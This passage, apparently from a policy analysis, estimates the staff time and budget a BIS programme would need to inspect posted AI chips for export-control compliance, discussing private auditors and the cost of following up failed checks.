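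Fist and Grunewald allowed less than ten minutes of staff time per posted chip, so inspecting 5,000 would take a little over 800 hours, about half of one person's working year. They still wanted 33 staff because someone has to receive the chips in each of 30 offices. They estimated that the programme would cost $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. They said it could handle 30,000, but at their figure of $200 per inspection, that many would bring the annual cost to almost $17 million. A pilot using part of the existing staff could have cost less than $1 million.

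IAPS reports that the administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, so even $17 million would be less than 4% of the budget. IAPS still doubts that the increase would be enough for all of the bureau's work. It suggests that exporters or accredited private auditors do some of the checking, though no system for accrediting them exists yet. Private auditors would add capacity quickly, but they may be reluctant to report a missing chip if the companies they inspect choose and pay them. BIS could assign the auditors itself and repeat a few of their checks.

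Following up failed checks may take more staff than the checks themselves. If 2% of 5,000 posted chips arrive late, damaged or not at all, BIS has 100 cases to investigate. Some will need a visit to a warehouse abroad, interviews and a search through several companies' sales records. Assuming an average of two weeks per case, all 100 would take about four full-time investigators a year, eight times the labour of examining all 5,000 chips.
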